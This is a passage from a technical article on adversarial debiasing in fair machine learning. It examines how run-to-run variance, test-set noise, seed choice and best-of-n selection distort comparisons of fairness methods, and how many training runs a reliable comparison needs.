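Choosing among saved versions also affects the curve. Saving one every 50 passes gives an oscillating run about 20 chances to produce a good version. The choice used validation data, so it is a legitimate part of the method, but someone who keeps the final weights instead may get a worse curve. These encoders were also trained without the reconstruction loss that LAFTR had in FFB, so they may not be as steady as LAFTR was there.

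### The rival methods

Most rankings compare adversarial debiasing with penalty methods. The gap penalty is based on the difference between the groups' average scores, and the prejudice remover (PRemover in FFB) penalizes an estimate of the mutual information between prediction and group.

HSIC, which Han and colleagues ranked best overall, works with pairs of people. It penalises the model if people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, proposed by Liu and colleagues, measures how little the groups' score distributions overlap. If p and q are the densities of men's and women's scores, it is

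D = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²) ]

D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The program estimates the integrals from pairs of people in a batch, using a kernel. This function treats two scores as similar if they are close together, and its bandwidth sets how close they must be.

For the yes-or-no decisions about the 200 made-up people in the first section, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is 0.075, between the gap penalty (0.19) and the mutual information (0.031). Halving the gap by raising the women's rate cuts the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty to about 0.022, less than a third of its former value. Because the same weight can have a different effect under each penalty, a fair comparison has to search a range of weights suited to each method rather than one range for all.

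The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues (2018) uses a chosen fairness limit instead of a fairness weight. It repeatedly trains an ordinary classifier on reweighted data, penalizing mistakes more heavily where they push the result past that limit. This produces several classifiers, and the method picks one at random for each decision. Simple post-processing methods instead adjust a finished model's output separately for each group. They usually require knowing a person's group when making the decision, which may be illegal or impractical.

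### Best accuracies in Begley and colleagues' experiments

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, compared Zhang's method with the reductions approach on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on COMPAS, with race. They also used Zhang's method to train a correction to an existing model instead of a new model. For each method, they reported the highest test accuracy among the models that met each fairness limit. The table shows some of the limits, and "none" means that no model met the limit.

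| Dataset and limit | Reductions | Zhang's method | Correction, trained with Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, parity gap up to 10 points | 84.71% | 84.65% | 84.74% |
| Adult, parity gap up to 0.5 points | none | 83.15% | 82.96% |
| Adult, equalized odds gap up to 2 points | 84.18% | 84.33% | 84.23% |
| Adult, equalized odds gap up to 1 point | none | 75.43% | 83.53% |
| Adult, equalized odds gap up to 0.5 points | none | 75.43% | none |
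| COMPAS, parity gap up to 0.5 points | 73.01% | 74.15% | 72.73% |
| COMPAS, equalized odds gap up to 2 points | 73.86% | 74.62% | 73.48% |
| COMPAS, equalized odds gap up to 1 point | 73.39% | 73.48% | 72.44% |
| COMPAS, equalized odds gap up to 0.5 points | 73.39% | 53.12% | 72.44% |

Zhang's method looks excellent for parity. It nearly eliminated the parity gap on Adult with accuracy above 83%, and it was the most accurate of the three methods on COMPAS at the strictest limit.

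The best accuracy drops sharply under strict equalized odds limits because no useful classifier meets them. On Adult, it falls from 84.33% to 75.43% when the limit tightens from 2 points to 1, and on COMPAS it falls from 73.48% to 53.12% when the limit tightens from 1 point to 0.5. The lower figures are the accuracies of collapsed classifiers, which meet every limit because their equalized odds gap is zero.

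In practice, then, an entry of 75.43% is much the same as "none". The reductions approach also failed to produce a model with an equalized odds gap of 1 point or less on Adult, but the table shows that failure as a blank instead of a low accuracy. A stricter table would exclude classifiers that give everyone the same prediction. A post-processing method by Hardt and colleagues did produce a useful model within the limit, with an accuracy of 82.77% and a gap of at most 0.5 points.

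#### Lucky test results

Begley and colleagues picked the best models by their test results, so some of these accuracies benefit from luck in the test set. This matters most on COMPAS, where the test set has only about 1,056 people. If they were split evenly among the four combinations of race and outcome, each would have 264 people, and changing one decision would move a group's true or false positive rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

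Even if a model were perfectly fair in the whole population, the measured difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the model would pass a limit of 0.5 points on both rates only about 1% of the time. Passing on this test set is therefore mostly due to chance, and whether the last row lists 53% or 73% for Zhang's method may depend on a few people.

The full results also suggest that very few models determine such a curve. On COMPAS, the best accuracy of Zhang's method is 74.62% at every equalized odds limit from 10 points down to 2. A single model with a gap of 2 points or less probably accounts for all five entries, but a curve plotted from them would make the method appear to become fairer without losing accuracy.

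#### The spread behind the best runs

In a separate experiment, Begley and colleagues looked at all the runs of Zhang's method, the correction, and a variant of adversarial debiasing that Adel and colleagues (2019) designed to be more stable. They varied the fairness weight, the number of layers in each network, the predictor's learning rate, the training length, and the number of adversary steps per predictor step (one or five). On COMPAS, they also varied the width of the networks. They ran every combination five times, which comes to 160 runs on Adult for each method and fairness weight.

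They then sorted the runs into four bands by fairness gap, the strictest being below 1 point, and plotted the distribution of accuracy in each band. The best accuracy in a band was similar for all three methods, but accuracy generally varied less and was higher on average with the correction, for both parity and equalized odds.

This reverses part of the ranking in the table. At the strictest parity limit, Zhang's method has the higher best accuracy on both datasets, by 0.19 points on Adult and 1.42 on COMPAS, but the correction is better on average. Someone who plans to train a single model therefore has good reason to prefer the correction, but that reason mostly disappears if they can train hundreds. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows why ranking methods by their best run can give a different result from ranking them by their average.

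The bands in the plots combine runs with different settings, so a wide band may mean that a method is sensitive to its settings, its seed, or both. Five runs per combination of settings would have been enough to roughly separate the two effects, but Begley and colleagues don't report them separately.

Second, the methods have different numbers of runs in each band. In the strictest parity band on Adult, Zhang's method has 183 runs, the correction has 103 and Adel and colleagues' variant has 39. The more runs a method has in a band, the higher its best accuracy there tends to be. If accuracy in the band were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point for every method, the best of 183 runs would on average be almost 0.6 points higher than the best of 39. Reaching the band more often is arguably a merit, but it should not raise a method's reported accuracy.

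The larger experiment also casts doubt on the collapse in the table. Begley and colleagues report that the best accuracy in each equalized odds band was comparable across methods in that experiment too. If that includes the band below 1 point on Adult, then Zhang's method can produce a useful model at that level of fairness, and the table's 75.43% is due to the networks and runs used there rather than a limit of the method.

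#### Training a correction

To train a correction, the researchers freeze an ordinary classifier that has already learned the task. A second network then computes a number c for each person, and the corrected score is

σ( σ⁻¹(original score) + c )

where σ is the sigmoid function. If the original score is 0.30 and c is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.39. If c is zero for everyone, nothing changes. Zhang's method trains only the second network, while the adversary receives the corrected scores.

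Begley and colleagues argue that this keeps the model "anchored" near an accurate solution, making it less likely to jump between local minima. The argument is plausible for early training, but it does not rule out collapse. In the experiments behind the table, the correction had the same structure as the original network and could in principle cancel it exactly, so training started from a different point but could still reach the same models.

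The approach has practical advantages besides stability. The original model can be any kind of program, including hand-written rules or a model available only over a network. A small correction may also take less compute to train than a large new model.

### How the best of ten runs reverses a ranking

Liu and colleagues' December 2025 comparison includes the numbers needed to calculate a selection effect. Some of its results on Adult appear in the previous sections, and the table adds the unconstrained baseline and AUC, the probability that a random person above the income line gets a higher score than a random person below it.

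| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 90.82 ± 0.23 | 16.52 ± 0.91 |
| Gap penalty | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 86.91 ± 0.80 | 1.29 ± 0.95 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 83.08 ± 0.75 | 16.3 ± 7.5 |

On average, adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by 4 points and did not change the parity gap. But the gap varied so much across runs that they can't all have been close to the average. For example, half of them might have had a gap of about 9 points and the other half about 24.

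Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments ten times, with a different split of the data each time. They don't give a separate number of runs for adversarial debiasing, so the calculation below assumes ten. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For adversarial debiasing, that is

81.58 + 1.54 × 1.26 = 83.5

and for the gap penalty it is

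82.42 + 1.54 × 0.39 = 83.0

The method with the lower average now has the higher accuracy. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of runs shows how the ranking depends on how many runs are done.

| Number of runs | Best adversarial run | Best gap penalty run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 84.7% | 83.4% |

The ranking changes at four runs. With ten runs each, the best adversarial model would be more accurate about three times out of four. The row for 100 runs should not be taken literally because it depends heavily on the normal distribution being accurate far from the mean.

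Part of the apparent gain from choosing the best run here would come from the luck of the test split. The baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.34 points across the same kind of splits, nearly as much as the gap penalty's 0.39, so the best gap penalty run would mostly be the one with the easiest test set. Subtracting the baseline's variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for the gap penalty and about 1.2 for adversarial debiasing. The adversarial method's spread therefore mostly reflects real differences between models, and removing the luck of the split would make the reversal slightly larger.

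#### What the reversal leaves out

The calculation ignores fairness altogether. It picks the most accurate adversarial run, which may well be one in which the adversary had no effect.

Adding a limit on the parity gap restores the original ranking. With a limit of 5 points, nearly every gap penalty run would qualify, so the best of ten would still have an accuracy of about 83.0%. If the adversarial method's gaps are also roughly normally distributed, only about 6% of its runs would qualify, and ten runs would include at least one such model about half the time. If accuracy and fairness are unrelated across runs, that model would average 81.6% accuracy. The true figure would probably be lower, because fairer models on this dataset tend to be less accurate.

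The reversal also disappears with AUC, where the best of ten runs would be 84.2 for adversarial debiasing and 88.1 for the gap penalty. AUC depends only on how the scores rank people. Adversarial debiasing varied slightly less in AUC than the gap penalty did, even though its accuracy varied three times as much. This suggests that its runs ranked people about equally well and differed mainly in how many scores were above the cut-off. If so, adjusting the cut-off after training might reduce the variation in accuracy, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

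### When adversarial debiasing looks worse than it is

Noise can also produce the opposite error. With the accuracies above, one adversarial run in ten would score below 80.0%. A researcher who trained each method once and got such a run would usually report that the gap penalty was ahead by more than 2 points, although the averages differ by only 0.84 points. A collapsed run, with an accuracy of about 75%, would be even more misleading.

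More runs don't help if the settings are bad. Begley and colleagues show that Zhang's method can reach 83.15% accuracy with a parity gap of at most 0.5 points on Adult, so adversarial debiasing can do better than a gap of 16 points. Liu and colleagues' gap penalty averaged 82.42% accuracy and a gap of 1.29 points. These results don't prove that Zhang's method is better than the gap penalty, because they compare the best of many runs with an average, on different splits.

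Liu and colleagues mainly tuned the fairness weight for each method. They say they chose settings by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-back parts of the training data, but they don't specify how they weighed accuracy against fairness.

| Method | Fairness weights tried | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 10 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Gap penalty | 11 | 0.5 to 4 |
| Prejudice remover | 8 | 0.05 to 1 |
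| HSIC | 15 | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 15 | 0.000001 to 150 |

The number of weights is similar across methods, but the ranges differ widely. The largest weight for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is 150 million times the smallest, while for adversarial debiasing the ratio is seven. The researchers also tuned a second setting for their own method, a penalty on large network weights. They list no settings for the adversary, such as its size or the number of steps it takes.

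Their learning rate for tabular data was 0.01. Begley and colleagues' larger experiment used the same rate for the adversary but 0.001 or 0.0001 for the predictor, so the adversary could keep up much more easily. Based on the earlier analysis of lag, this should make training more stable. It may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results, although the networks and the form of adversarial debiasing also differed.

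Poor settings can ruin a penalty method too. When Liu and colleagues varied the bandwidth of the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty on Adult, accuracy at the two smallest bandwidths, 0.5 and 1, was 24.8%, about what a classifier would get by predicting an income above $50,000 for everyone. The parity gaps were only 4.3 and 3.4 points, which Liu and colleagues rightly call misleading. The AUC was still about 85, so the scores ranked people well and the cut-off was at fault. Liu and colleagues instead describe the classifier as nearly random.

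The same paper also shows how unreliable a single figure per setting can be. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1 had an accuracy of 84.7% in a comparison of kernels, but apparently the same configuration had an accuracy of 24.8% in the comparison of bandwidths. The cause could be the seed, an unreported change in settings or a mistake in one of the tables. At a bandwidth of 10, which Liu and colleagues recommend, the parity gap was 20.3 points, larger than the baseline's, although their main results give an average of 2.4 for the method. Someone who saw only that run would rank the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty below adversarial debiasing on parity.

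## What repeated training runs measure and how many are needed

Published standard deviations often combine variation from training with variation from the test set. Suitable experiments can separate the two and show which random choices in training matter most.

### Sources of variation

| Source | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Many runs with different starting weights and the same data order |
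| Data order | Many runs with the same starting weights and different data orders |
| Train-test split | Many runs with a new split each time and all other random choices fixed |
| Finite test set | One finished model, measured on many resampled versions of the test set |
| Software | Many runs with the same seed, data and split |

One seed usually controls both the initial weights and the data order, so measuring their effects separately requires two random number generators. In adversarial debiasing, varying only the adversary's initial weights would show how much a run's results depend on getting a good adversary.

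A new split is hard to interpret because it changes both the training data and the test data. The test set's contribution is the easiest to measure because doing so requires no further training. A procedure called the bootstrap draws people from the test set at random, with repeats allowed, to form a new set of the same size, and then recalculates the gap. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the gap depends on who happened to be in the test set.

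### Noise from the test set

For the parity gap, a formula gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap. If a share p of n men and a share r of m women get positive predictions, the standard error of the gap is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + r(1 − r)/m ]

The Adult test set of Zhang and colleagues has 10,860 men and 5,421 women. With positive rates near 20% in both groups, the standard error of the difference between the rates is 0.7 points. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, adversarial debiasing had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Variances from independent sources add, so noise from a test set of this size would explain less than 1% of the variance of adversarial debiasing.

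With ordinary training, by contrast, the ten baseline runs of Han and colleagues on Adult had a standard deviation of 0.69 points, which test noise alone could produce. These runs therefore show little about seed variation except that it is small.

Test noise is much larger on the German credit dataset, which has only 1,000 people. The table again assumes positive rates of 20%.

| Test set | Women | Men | Standard error of the parity gap |
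|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,421 | 10,860 | 0.7 points |
| German credit, all 1,000 people | 310 | 690 | 2.7 points |
| German credit, 200 people held out | 62 | 138 | 6.1 points |

With 200 people in the test set, a classifier that is fair in the wider population would show an average gap of about 5 points by chance, because the published measure ignores the gap's direction. Training may therefore explain little of the standard deviation of 4.4 points that Han and colleagues found on this dataset.

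Even on Adult, the equal opportunity gap is noisy because few women in the test set earn above $50,000. At typical true positive rates, the gap's standard error is about 2.2 points, which is most of the 2.9 points observed across the ten baseline runs.

### Data order and initial weights

Within training, the order of the data seems to matter far more than the initial weights. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on the ACS income task with a fixed split and no fairness method. They varied both the initial weights and the data order in 50 runs, only the weights in another 50, and only the data order in another 50. They measured unfairness as the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates.

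Runs that differed only in their initial weights ended with similar levels of unfairness, while runs that differed only in data order varied about as much as runs that differed in both. Unfairness also rose and fell together from epoch to epoch in runs with the same data order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.04 for runs with the same initial weights. The pattern was similar for the parity gap, on two other datasets, and with other batch sizes and learning rates.

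The most recent training batches have the largest effect on a model's unfairness. When trained on the same further batches, 1,000 saved models from different runs soon reached similar levels of unfairness. Predictions changed most for small groups. The share of high-earning women whose predictions changed late in training was almost twice the share in any other group.

Ganesh and colleagues suggest that measuring one training run at many epochs could replace repeated runs with less compute. The models saved at epochs 100 to 300 of a single run had almost the same distribution of unfairness as the final models of 200 separate runs.

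This shortcut is risky for adversarial debiasing, which the study did not test, because it works only if a network's behavior soon stops depending on its starting point. A collapsed run may stay collapsed, and then all 200 epochs would show the same failure. Mourrat's game also shows that the initial weights can determine whether two-network training settles.

### Identical seeds can produce different models

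Fixing every seed doesn't remove variation caused by the software. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but subtracting first gives 1. A graphics card adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and training can amplify the resulting differences.

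In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues tested 22 debiasing techniques and five baselines on image classifiers, training each 16 times with the same seed, data order and initial weights. The largest difference in parity gap between runs of the same technique was 12.6 points, from 27.3 to 39.9. That technique was a penalty method, so large differences between runs are not unique to adversarial training.

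The largest range for an adversarial technique was 11.8 points, on disparate impact. Disparate impact is one minus the ratio of the lower positive rate to the higher one, so zero means parity. The table shows the range of disparate impact across 16 runs, in percentage points.

| Task | Baseline | Two adversarial techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in color and grayscale images | 2.0 | 5.1 and 11.8 |
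| Objects in photographs of men and women | 2.6 | 2.4 and 3.7 |
| Actions in photographs of men and women | 0.8 | 0.8 and 1.0 |

The range of 11.8 points came from gradient reversal in the first task, where the "sensitive attribute" is whether an image is in color. In the other two tasks, results from the adversarial techniques varied about as much as those from ordinary training.

A single run can also make gradient reversal look better than its baseline when it is worse on average. Qian and colleagues measured bias amplification, which is how much more strongly a label is associated with a group in the predictions than in the data. One gradient reversal run had 6.1% bias amplification, better than the 7.8% of one baseline run, but over 16 runs gradient reversal averaged 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%. In 14 of the study's 154 comparisons, a technique was worse than its baseline on average but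 could look better in a single run.

Such differences can matter legally. Two runs of another technique, again with the same seed, had disparate impacts of 17.9% and 20.4%, on either side of a 20% threshold used in a US court case. But Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to 2020 and found that only 11 had used repeated runs.

### Fairness usually varies more than accuracy

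Parity gaps vary more than accuracy partly because accuracy is calculated from everyone in the test set, while a parity gap is the difference between two rates, each estimated from fewer people. On the Adult test set, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, less than half that of the parity gap. In Han and colleagues' baseline results, the standard deviations of the two measures differ by a similar factor.

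| Dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| German credit | 2.03 | 4.35 | 1.77 |
| COMPAS | 0.80 | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| KDDCensus | 0.48 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| ACS income | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Even in ordinary training, whether fairness varies more than performance depends on how each is measured. The parity gap varies two to three times as much as accuracy on every dataset in the table, but ABCC, which compares the groups' whole score distributions, varies less than accuracy on two of them. On the Portuguese bank's records, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for accuracy, 4.3 for the parity gap and 11.1 for the F1 score, a performance measure that ignores correct negative predictions.

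### How much the adversary adds

In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Adult, the parity gap varied about eight times as much with adversarial debiasing as with ordinary training, and accuracy almost four times as much. With the gap penalty, both measures varied hardly more than with ordinary training. Qian and colleagues' gradient reversal result is similar, with a range about six times the baseline's, but their other two tasks show almost no increase. The extra variation therefore depends too heavily on the task and settings to be given as a single figure.

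In the 2024 benchmark rerun by Ganesh and colleagues, adversarial debiasing also had the highest ambiguity on Adult. Ambiguity is less useful on COMPAS because 93% of people already got a different prediction from at least one ordinary model, so an adversary could raise it only slightly.

Some extra variation might come from pursuing fairness by any method. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) tested non-adversarial methods that reweight the training data or adjust finished predictions. They found large fluctuations on new data and argue that a fairness constraint necessarily increases variance, by an amount that depends on the groups' base rates. Liu and colleagues' gap penalty gave steady results, which suggests that this effect can be small on a large dataset.

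Whether debiasing appears to increase variance also depends on how researchers measure it. Qian and colleagues reported higher fairness variance after debiasing in 53 of their 154 comparisons, but they first normalized the results to remove the effect of the average. On a relative scale, a method that cuts the fairness gap from 16 points to 1 looks much less stable even if the spread in points stays the same. The spread in points matters more to someone who has a fixed limit on the gap.

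### Seeds and test samples in a speech model

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, September 2026) separates training variation from test noise. It defines fairness as similar error rates across groups in speech recognition. The researchers adapted an existing speech model without an adversary, using six seeds and varying how strongly the model compresses the audio. All runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect the results only through the data order and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

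For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the word error rate differed by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds, but a bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Reporting only that interval would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

A larger test set does little to reduce variation across training seeds. When one study expanded its accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

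One experiment compared the effects of seed and compression by training a model for each combination of three seeds and three compression levels. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. But for gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%. With a larger and more varied training set, the seed mostly had less influence than compression.

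Across the six seeds, the error rate differed by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings of the same kind as the training data but by 8.57 points on a different collection, so testing on familiar data would not have revealed this variation. With dropout turned off, 78% of the variation between seeds in the ethnicity gap remained, so Ginjala and colleagues think data order is probably the main cause, as in Ganesh and colleagues' 2023 study.

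### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across runs, and their true averages differ by d. The number of runs per method needed to detect the difference is roughly

n = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / d²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The table uses the standard deviations from Liu and colleagues' comparison, which are 7.5 points for adversarial debiasing and 0.9 for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

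| True difference in parity gap | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 18 |
| 2 points | 112 |
| 1 point | 448 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats the standard deviations as known. Estimating them from the runs raises that number from 18 to about 20, and three runs would be too few even for a 14-point difference.

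Studies of adversarial debiasing typically use three to ten runs. By the same formula, three runs per method can reliably detect only differences above 12 points, five runs above 9.5, and ten runs above 6.7. Ten runs were therefore enough for Liu and colleagues to show that adversarial debiasing, with their settings, left a gap about 14 points larger than their own penalty did, but would not be enough to rank two methods whose gaps differ by 2 points. With a single run of each method, the gaps would have to differ by almost 15 points to exceed ordinary variation between runs.

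Dividing the runs equally is wasteful when one method's results vary much less between runs. For a 2-point difference, 124 adversarial runs and 15 penalty runs are about as informative as 112 of each, for a total of 139 runs instead of 224.

Repeated training is much faster on tabular data than on images. One adversarial run on Adult took Ganesh and colleagues about 1 minute 40 seconds, so 112 runs would take just over three hours. Qian and colleagues' 432 image models took 7,117 hours to train, or about 16 hours each, so 18 runs would take 12 days on one machine.

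Ginjala and colleagues' calculation for speech gives similarly mixed results. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio of error rates takes five seeds per system for ethnicity but 94 for accent. They warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because six runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

#### Estimating the spread itself

Judging whether a method is unstable requires measuring how much its results vary between runs, which takes many runs. If results are normally distributed and ten runs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 5.2 to 13.7. With three runs and the same standard deviation, it is 3.9 to 47. Ten runs per method are plenty to distinguish a standard deviation of 7.5 from one of 0.9, but detecting that one method has twice the standard deviation of another takes about 18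 runs of each.

Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If one run in ten collapses, a set of three runs will include no collapse 73% of the time, and a set of ten will include none 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can sometimes use fewer runs by training both methods with the same seeds and comparing the results seed by seed, as Rivas and Frank do. The table shows how much higher the true positive rate was for men than for women on adversarially altered records from the Adult dataset. It compares logistic regression with robustness training alone to logistic regression with robustness training and a limit on the parity gap.

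| Seed | Robustness training | With parity limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14.2 | −6.5 | −20.7 |
| 1 | +21.1 | +3.1 | −18.1 |
| 2 | +12.9 | −4.8 | −17.7 |

Each method's results vary by 4 to 5 points across seeds, but the difference between the two methods on the same seed has a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. Seed 1 gives men a larger advantage under both methods, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared effect. Without pairing runs by seed, the same precision would take about 16 times as many runs, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of that figure.

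The seed here also determines the split, so both methods share the same test set. Pairing would help less if the seed controlled only the weights and data order. An adversary has its own initial weights, and drawing them can change every later random number, so the two methods may train on the data in different orders even with the same seed. Using a separate random number generator for each purpose, such as initializing the adversary or ordering the data, prevents this.

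Pairing also helps little when one method accounts for nearly all the variation. With standard deviations of 7.5 and 0.9, even perfectly correlated runs would only reduce the number of pairs needed for a 5-point difference from 18 to 14.

### Reporting every run

Plotting each run as a point shows collapsed runs and other clusters that an average hides. It also shows whether the fairer runs are the less accurate ones, which separate standard deviations for accuracy and fairness can't show.

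If a paper publishes a table of its runs with the seed, data split and settings for each, readers can separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the settings and recalculate the results for any fairness limit.

### Confidence bands around a trade-off curve

A band around a curve can show uncertainty about the average of many runs or about the result of a single run. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 7.5 points across ten runs at one fairness weight. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about ±5.4 points, which is useful for comparing methods. Someone who will train only one model needs the 95% prediction interval for the next run, which is about ±18 points.

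Checking many points on a curve also increases the chance of error. If a curve has 14 fairness weights, each with its own independent 95% interval, there is a 51% chance that at least one interval misses its true value, so a band meant to cover the whole curve must be wider than the individual intervals.

In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) instead put a band around the best curve achievable on a dataset. They train one network that takes the fairness weight as an input, so a single run produces a whole curve. They measure its accuracy and fairness on calibration data from people kept out of training.

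With n people in that set, a simple bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval for accuracy of

± √[ ln(40) / 2n ]

The margin is ±1.9 points for a tenth of the Adult dataset, or about 4,900 people, and ±5.5 points for a tenth of COMPAS. Combining these margins for accuracy and fairness gives the upper edge of the band, which is valid even if the network trained badly, because the best possible model is at least as fair. The lower edge is harder to find because nobody knows how far the network is from the best model. Taufiq and colleagues estimate this gap by training two more models separately and lowering the edge if either does better.

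Across the datasets and fairness measures, 45% of the adversarial method's results were above the band, meaning they were probably less fair than they could have been at the same accuracy. The shares were 14% and 33% for two penalty methods and 21% for the reductions approach. This is good evidence that the adversarial runs often missed achievable trade-offs, but it doesn't show whether the seed, the settings or the method was the cause.

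The band's 95% guarantee covers chance variation in which people are included in the calibration data. It treats the trained network as fixed, so it does not predict the curve another training run would produce. Taufiq and colleagues also show that one model tested on two samples from COMPAS can produce visibly different curves. Separating test noise from seed variation therefore requires both repeated training and resampled test data.

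### Choosing a good seed

Choosing the best of several models on validation data is legitimate and works well with enough data. On a validation set as large as the Adult test set, a standard deviation of 7.5 points mostly reflects real differences between models, so most of the chosen model's advantage should carry over to separate test data.

The researcher keeps the model because the seed has no lasting value. Qian and colleagues showed that the same seed can give a different model on the next run, and new training data would change the data order anyway. A company that retrains every month therefore has to repeat the search each time.

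When comparing methods, the search for the best model is part of the method, so each repetition includes the whole search. If a method trains ten models and keeps the one that performs best on validation data, each repetition takes ten runs, and 18 repetitions take 180.

Choosing which result to report by its performance on test data inflates that result. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), call this practice discrimination hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers keep analyzing data until something looks statistically significant. They trained four kinds of model to reduce the parity gap between the sexes, using ten random splits of mortgage records from Boston and of the German credit data. The table shows the average gaps and the gaps on the split that most favored logistic regression.

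| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, selected split | German credit, average | German credit, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average for both datasets, but the fairest on the selected splits. On German credit, test noise could explain this reversal. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 200 people. If a model's true fairness gap were always 5 points, the smallest of ten gaps measured on separate test sets of that size would typically be about 1 point.

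Black and colleagues still support using the differences between runs to find fairer models. They want developers to record every analysis, register their fairness tests in advance and check fairness as rigorously as performance.

### The search for less discriminatory models

Whether companies should have to search in this way is a legal question in the United States. A firm can be liable if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the debate. Supporters of a duty to search point out that firms control their own training and can sometimes reduce disparities without losing accuracy. Critics doubt that the gains are meaningful and object that a search has no clear stopping point, because the next model might always be fairer.

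The search for a fairer model can stop once another run is unlikely to improve on the best one so far. If runs are independent and ties are rare, the chance that the next run will be fairer than all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1) before any results are known. After 60 runs, it is below 2%. Hays and colleagues turn this idea into a stopping rule for a firm that looks at its results as it goes. The firm decides in advance how large an expected improvement would justify training one more model, and it stops when an upper bound on the expected improvement falls below that amount.

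The bound multiplies the largest possible improvement by a limit on the chance of any improvement. Without further assumptions, the largest possible improvement is the best gap so far, because a gap can't fall below zero. After t models, and with an error probability of δ, the limit on the chance is

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Suppose the best gap so far is 5 points, training another model is worthwhile only if it is expected to narrow the gap by at least 0.1 points, and δ is 5%. The firm can then stop after about 450 models. If it can assume that fairer models are no more common than less fair ones in the relevant range, the largest expected improvement halves and about 205 models are enough.

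In practice, a search may need far fewer models. In experiments by Hays and colleagues on Adult, employment data and mortgage records, the expected gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases gains were tiny after fewer than 10. But these experiments used logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Adversarial debiasing can vary much more between runs, so additional runs might remain useful for longer.

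The stopping rule shows when further searching is unlikely to help, but a firm still needs fresh data to measure how fair its chosen model is.

Another objection is that models of similar accuracy can disagree about many individuals. Choosing among such models can reduce the gap between groups, but whether an applicant gets a loan may then depend on which of two equally accurate models is chosen.

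## Whether the instability can be removed

FFB's evidence doesn't quite support its conclusion that adversarial debiasing is inherently unstable. Even if the method's runs vary more than those of rival methods and tuning does not fix this, training against an adversary may not be the cause. Tuning changes a method's settings, but researchers can also change the adversary's loss, its position or the kind of model it is. LAFTR, which ran steadily in the same benchmark, differs from AdvDebias in its adversary's loss and position.

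### Whether runs always scatter

Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.5 points in the parity gap on Adult, which is the clearest evidence of scatter. But two studies, one with decision trees and one with text, appear to get steady results.

#### The fairness adjuster study

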